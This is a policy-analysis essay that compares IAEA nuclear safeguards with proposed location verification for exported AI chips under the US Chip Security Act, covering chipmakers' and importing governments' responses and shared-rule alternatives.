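Damage to a plant need not end verification if the host state cooperates. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station, but by the end of 2014 the IAEA had re-verified all the nuclear material there except what was in three reactors that were too radioactive to enter. The IAEA kept those reactors under surveillance.

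### A failed lock or a working alarm

These cases can be read as evidence that built-in verification fails when it is most needed. Cameras and seals have worked for decades in Japan, which few governments expect to divert nuclear material, but have stopped working in the states that cause most concern. When the United States, Britain and Canada first called for nuclear safeguards in November 1945, they warned that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

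The other reading is that safeguards were only supposed to prevent such a state from cheating secretly, not from cheating openly. North Korea had to cut the seals in front of inspectors, 10 days before the last inspectors left. Without seals, it could have moved the rods a few at a time and denied it. The risk of being seen may also have deterred other governments from trying, though nobody can measure that effect.

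The second reading fits North Korea in 2002 better than it fits Iran. A state can avoid an open break by building a plant without monitoring instruments, as Iran did at Fordow. It can also give up its commitments one at a time, so that no single step seems serious enough for a strong response. Since June 2025, other governments have not been able to tell how much of Iran's silence is concealment and how much is a response to the attacks, which makes the silence less informative as a warning.

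A clear alarm helps only if other governments respond in time. The Security Council took almost four years to impose nuclear sanctions on North Korea, and the Board took 15 months to report Iran's breach to the Council. Better cameras would not have shortened either delay. Governments could have agreed in advance how to respond if a host cut a seal or withheld recordings, instead of starting negotiations after the warning. But the host's allies could still have blocked the response, and governments would have needed a way to tell equipment the host disabled from equipment destroyed in a war.

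## How governments, chipmakers and buyers have received verification in chips

A state accepts nuclear inspection by signing an agreement with the IAEA. The United States is close to introducing verification for AI chips more simply, by making it a condition of export. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress first proposed in May 2025, would apply to advanced AI chips sold to any foreign country, whether or not its government had agreed.

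### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a recent full version of the Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor in the House, offered it on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This version covers AI accelerators already under US export controls, computers that contain them, and functionally equivalent products. It exempts central processors, network switches, anything not meant for data centres, and all chips in the United States.

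The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have to require a mechanism for each exported chip that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department names. The rule would also apply when a chip already abroad moves to another country or changes hands within the same country. A chip exported before the rule took effect would be exempt as long as it stayed with the same user.

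The department could accept any of these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements accounting for all the chips, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

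The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Ireland might only have to submit an inventory, while a reseller in a country known for smuggling might have to accept pings and audits. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular chip will report its location. It also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

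The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If that were 31 December 2026, they would be:

| Latest date | What the department has to do |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 27 September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and put the requirement into effect |
| 31 December 2028 | Report on whether to strengthen the mechanisms, then again each year for three years |
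| 31 December 2030 | Require the first set of stronger mechanisms, if it wants them |

Rehman objects that these periods are far too long, though she notes that the department could act sooner. If smuggling continued at the rate estimated for 2024 and 2025, about 225,000 more chips would reach China in the year before the first requirement took effect.

Under Huizenga's text, the department would decide whether companies must report suspected diversion. It may require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for checks and repairs. Without that requirement, a company might notice that a customer's chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS until asked. The department could also keep a register of every chip's location and current user, as CSET and IAPS recommend, but the Act would not require it to.

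The clause on kill switches is also limited. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's wording contains no such prohibition and leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, so the law would not guarantee buyers that the United States will never disable their chips.

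### From location checks to keeping track of chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the bill on 8 May 2025, and eight House members followed a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them, Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill he cosponsored dealt only with tracking at first and left further mechanisms for study.

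Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was stricter than the version Huizenga offered a year later:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | The department decides |
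| Further mechanisms | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | The department decides |
| Checking what a chip computes | The department must study methods | Not mentioned |

The changes came gradually. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee already listed audits and company certifications among the permitted mechanisms. The version filed in August allowed a year instead of 180 days but still required a mechanism that permitted location verification (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the requirement applied only as far as it was consistent with the department's own recommendations, which gave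 officials much more freedom.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, estimated that BIS's extra work would take ten full-time staff and $12 million through 2031 (CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). It also expected the bill's private-sector mandates to cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves. Exporters have no right to a licence, so the office doesn't count a new condition for getting one as a mandate. It counted only the private cost of giving the department information on request, so the estimate isn't evidence that verification would be cheap for chip companies.

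In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that Senate leaders planned to put the Act in a package of amendments to the defence bill. The package was also to include two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and her unnamed sources said the three measures had changed very little.

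The Act was not yet law, because the negotiators had not released the final text and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's prospects are good. However, negotiators dropped another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. The final wording could also still differ from Huizenga's.

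### What chipmakers say is feasible

The industry's main public objection has been that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published three weeks before the committee vote. CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers in a joint letter to evaluate the proposals with industry and with NIST, the US standards agency, before writing any requirement into law. These criticisms apply better to Cotton's bill than to Huizenga's later text, which allows audits and company statements and starts with a study.

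Nvidia's statements suggest that location checks are feasible. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the company called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

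Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own because he supports the bill, but Nvidia had already told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, the company required neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. The word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because nobody has published results from a large ping system whose targets were trying to cheat.

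Nvidia also changed its account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling (The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*). In October 2026 the company described the known diversion as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 1 December, Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

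Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement the day before that testimony, while lawmakers were deciding what to put in the defence bill. Political pressure probably influenced the timing. Nvidia may also benefit if it has a working system before officials write the rules, because the department could accept Fleet Intelligence as one of the permitted mechanisms. The company would then help verify its own exports, the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

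### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said it expected US permission to resume sales after a ban of about three months. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

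Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that they had no kill switches either, and should not have them. He argued that building in such controls would be a gift to hackers. He rejected some advocates' comparison of them to the functions that locate or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those functions and can choose not to use them.

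His argument allowed for monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to, and four months later Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as software of that kind. The 2026 requirement for neoclouds fits his argument less well, because these customers can no longer freely decline the software.

Nvidia could not easily have proved that its denial was true, because it had no arrangement with the Chinese regulator for the kind of joint examination that nuclear inspectors and their hosts can use.

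Chinese officials then discouraged purchases. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November, the government had reportedly told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

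China's other reasons make it hard to tell how much verification mattered in this sequence, which is often cited as evidence that verification drives buyers away. The government wanted to support domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and Washington had just shown that it could cut off the H20 at any time. The alleged backdoor may have been a real worry, a convenient argument or both. The dispute still shows that a proposal can affect trust before it becomes law. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months before the regulator summoned Nvidia, and no committee had voted on it.

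### What other importing governments have accepted

Other governments' statements about smuggling and export controls give some idea of how they might respond to verification, although the statements don't deal specifically with pings.

Singapore enforces export controls that are agreed multilaterally. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that the country was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but that it expected companies there to take account of any that applied to them. A unilateral US requirement would therefore bind a Singaporean data centre through its contract with the supplier, while the government could decide how far to help enforce it.

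In July 2025, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting advanced US AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, would need a Malaysian permit. Malaysian officials do the checking under this system, whereas US pings would go to a server controlled by a foreign government or company.

Buyers in the Gulf have accepted stricter terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. They could not have bought the chips without US approval, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what a buyer with more choice would do.

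In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones to keep the technology from leaking to destinations of concern. Shared requirements may make location checks easier to accept, but the EU did not agree to put reporting functions in specific chips.

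Southeast Asian buyers now have more at stake. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been using computing power to train AI models (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Location checks would do little to stop Chinese companies from using chips in those countries remotely.

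### An exporter's condition and a host's consent

Export conditions also have a long history in the nuclear field. Japan accepted its first inspections to get Canadian uranium, but the IAEA carried them out under an agreement that Japan had signed. The Chip Security Act would keep the supplier's leverage without involving an international inspectorate:

| | Comprehensive nuclear safeguards | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
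|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The host state, by signing an agreement | The buyer, by accepting the terms of sale |
| Who checks | The IAEA | US officials, or companies they accept |
| Rules for the leading powers | Nuclear-weapon states offer some civilian plants for inspection | Chips in the United States are exempt |
| Who can change the rules | The state and the IAEA together | The US government |
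| Where a host can object | Before the IAEA's Board | In US public consultations, or by refusing to buy |

As its one concession to host states, Huizenga's text requires the department to explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws protect private data or require companies to store it in the country, and to be flexible if necessary. The department must consult companies, technical experts and researchers, but it doesn't have to consult foreign governments.

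A host government can obstruct the checks even if nobody sought its consent. It could forbid data centres to answer foreign pings, or refuse to admit American auditors. BIS has had a policy on blocked visits since October 2022. If a government prevents a visit to a customer for 60 days, BIS can start to list the company as unverified, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move to restrict the company's access to US technology much more severely. The policy puts pressure on the government through a company that may have done nothing wrong.

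Exempting chips in the United States from location checks is harder to justify politically than technically. A chip that is still in its owner's data centre in Texas doesn't need to be checked for smuggling into China. But buyers elsewhere could make the same complaint about unequal burdens that led President Johnson to offer American civilian nuclear plants for inspection in 1967. US companies could partly answer it by running the same location software in their American data centres, even if the results had no use in export enforcement.

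Buyers also have reason to wonder whether location checks will lead to stricter controls. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae. If it passed, Washington might be able to stop the chips of a government that had agreed only to location checks.

### Lost customers or new markets

Opponents think a mandate would damage trust in American chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of this in its March statement, and DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argued that compulsory tracking would make the US government appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips voluntarily. Security experts also see a risk of new vulnerabilities.

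Supporters expect verification to increase sales. According to Cotton's bill, better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. In a letter to congressional leaders, six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (NBC News). Such companies would probably gain business from the Act. The trade associations opposing it represent companies that would bear its costs.

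The two predictions concern different buyers. Suppose a chipmaker sells 100,000 chips a year to countries that can already buy freely, and could sell another 20,000 to countries where Washington now refuses licences. If verification reduces sales to the first group by 5%, the chipmaker loses 5,000 sales. It could make up for that loss only if Washington approved a quarter of the sales it now refuses.

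The Act doesn't guarantee any such approvals. Under Huizenga's text, the department's reports must include any recommendations for easing export rules for countries that accept the mechanisms, but these aren't binding. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of licences the department denies. The approvals for G42 and Humain are better evidence for the supporters, because the US government did grant access in exchange for security conditions. But those deals also served wider diplomatic and commercial aims, and the government might have approved them with weaker conditions.

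Buyers can switch suppliers only if another supplier has enough comparable chips. The Act in effect provides for that possibility, because it lets the department waive the Act's requirements if the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and harm national security interests. To do so, the department must also find that its other powers have not dealt adequately with a large volume of foreign chips outside the rules, and give Congress a quantitative analysis.

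Huang also argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. This is an objection to sales bans rather than to verification, because a chip sold with verification would still compete with Huawei's if China agreed to buy it. The H20 dispute suggests that China might not, and the AI Overwatch Act would prohibit the most attractive sales anyway.

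For the next few years, verification seems more likely to open than to close markets where buyers would otherwise be refused chips or face long delays. It offers much less to a European cloud company that can already get the chips it orders. The risk of losing customers will grow as Chinese chips improve, and buyers may then remember how the United States used its position when they had little choice.

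### What shared rules would offer

Nuclear exporters faced the same risk of losing customers to suppliers with looser terms. The United States passed a law in 1978 that required most buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, but exporters in other countries could still sell without that condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made the condition a common rule only in 1992. After that, buyers who disliked it had far fewer alternatives.

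A similar agreement among the few countries that design chips or make chipmaking equipment would discourage switching, but it would not give importing states a say in the rules. FlexHEGs could, because changing a chip's rules would require signatures from enough members of an agreed group of states. Suppose the group has four exporters and eight importers, and any change needs nine signatures. The exporters could not tighten a rule unless at least five importers signed, and the importers could not loosen one unless at least one exporter signed.

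Such a system could also apply the same rules to American and Chinese data centres, which an export condition cannot do. Experts from any member state could check the guarantee processor against its published design, so an importer would not have to rely on the manufacturer's answer to the question China asked Nvidia in 2025.

But shared signatures protect only the chips a state already has. An exporter that lost a vote could stop selling new ones, and within a few years the old chips would be of little use for frontier AI. The guarantee processor also doesn't exist yet. And the United States would have to share a power it can currently use alone. It has the most leverage, and the least reason to bargain, while buyers have few other suppliers.

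Some of the benefit is available without new hardware. The Commerce Department could have an independent body run the landmark servers, and give each host government the results for chips on its territory. It could also agree in writing never to give the location software the ability to disable a chip, and let the host's experts examine each update. A host such as Singapore or Malaysia would then have some control over what it had accepted, although Washington could still withdraw from the arrangement.
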